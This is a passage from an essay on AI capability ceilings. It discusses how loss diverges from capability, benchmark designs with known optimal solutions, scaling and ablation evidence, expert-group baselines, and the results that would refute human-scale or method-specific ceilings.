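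The two measures also diverged in 2026, when loss began to fall faster but capability indices stayed on their earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use many output tokens together. A model that gets better at predicting single tokens might not improve as much at using a long chain of them to solve a problem.

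Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how poorly loss can measure ability. A model could surely be very capable without using the letter Z. But if it assigns Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test.

### More informative tests

If we know the best possible result on a task, we can tell whether a system had room to do better. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*, propose computer-generated puzzles in which an agent builds an object from raw materials. Researchers set the number of steps in each puzzle's shortest solution. Every system gets one attempt at each puzzle, with a limited number of actions, and its ceiling is the highest difficulty at which it solves at least 70% of the puzzles. The paper's results are of little use because it doesn't identify the systems it tested. However, the design avoids a fixed maximum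 score because researchers can keep generating puzzles that require more steps.

Suppose people need 40 steps on average for puzzles that can be solved in 25, and a machine levels off at 38. It has saved only two of the 15 steps it could have saved, so something other than the task stopped it. If people already needed only 26 steps, no machine could do much better. Researchers can find the shortest solution to a small puzzle by exhaustive search, so they can measure the room for improvement without having a highly intelligent machine. They can't do this for legal arguments or business plans, where human-scale ceilings are most disputed, because nobody can compute the best possible one.

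Researchers can test how a system's error rate changes as it gets more computing power. Suppose the best people make mistakes on 12% of a set of problems. If a machine's error rate falls from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5% with successive tenfold increases in computing power, it passes human level without slowing down. If the rate instead falls from 40% to 20%, 13% and 11.5%, something is limiting the machine near human level. The cause could be a faulty answer key or missing information, so researchers would need to check the remaining mistakes by hand. People should also get more time, since giving only the machine extra resources would exaggerate its lead.

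Swapping one part of a system at a time can show which limit applies. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods from different years between 2019 and 2025 with collections of text from different years. Over that period, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better models helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the same holds for the largest systems, a shortage of good data could slow progress more than a shortage of new model designs. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. But Patel and Han used small models and fairly easy tests, and they didn't study reinforcement learning, which lets models generate some of their own data.

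Unfamiliar kinds of task are another good test, because developers can't have trained for them. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but an index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2 did not. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration elsewhere reflects what developers chose to train for, as we would expect from a method ceiling.

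Researchers could list many families of tasks in advance and draw some at random, so that the selection favours neither side. If a machine beat the human baseline on all of 20 families drawn this way, we could be 95% confident that it would do so on at least 86% of the list. A thousand questions from one family wouldn't support that conclusion, even if the machine answered them all correctly.

Groups of experts are a better baseline than individuals for detecting a universal ceiling, and they can provide evidence even without a machine to test. If a well-organised team does far better work than its best member could do alone in the same total working time, the best individual was not near the limit. The team must be judged on a single final answer, because the best of several attempts will usually beat a single attempt by luck.

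Genewein and colleagues mention a more demanding comparison, which they decided not to use as their definition of superintelligence. A machine would qualify if it did virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. If experts can improve the machine's work, it hasn't reached the limit of the task. If they can't, the machine may be far beyond them, or both may be at that limit. Researchers could find out which by using more computing power or comparing the work with a known optimum.

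### Results that would count against each hypothesis

Chess engines far outperform humans, so a human-scale ceiling can't apply to every task. Anyone defending such a ceiling has to limit it to something like open-ended work, such as choosing research problems or running a company. That narrower claim would be hard to defend if a machine outperformed organised groups of experts by a large margin on randomly chosen kinds of open-ended work. The margin would have to be measured on a meaningful scale, such as the cost of reaching the same result.

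The general claim that ceilings differ by task is almost impossible to refute, because people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly but are far from perfect at chess. Claims about particular tasks can be refuted. For example, if bots beat professional forecasters by a wide margin for several seasons, using the same public information, that would show that the professionals were not close to the limit of political forecasting.

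Two results would count against a proposed method ceiling. One is that today's methods keep improving well past the predicted level with only more computing power. The other is that progress remains stuck even after developers change the algorithms, data and hardware, which would suggest a limit in the task itself. Anyone who predicts a method ceiling should also say in advance what would count as a new method, because otherwise any later success could be attributed to one.

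A very high ceiling would become less plausible if several unrelated methods stalled just above the best people, on tests that allow much higher scores. One stall would be weak evidence, because a ceiling on that method alone would also explain it. But if each method were equally likely to stall in any of ten ranges of ability, three unrelated methods would all stall in the range just above human level only one time in a thousand. Three language models trained on much the same human writing wouldn't be unrelated, so at least one method would have to learn mainly from something else.
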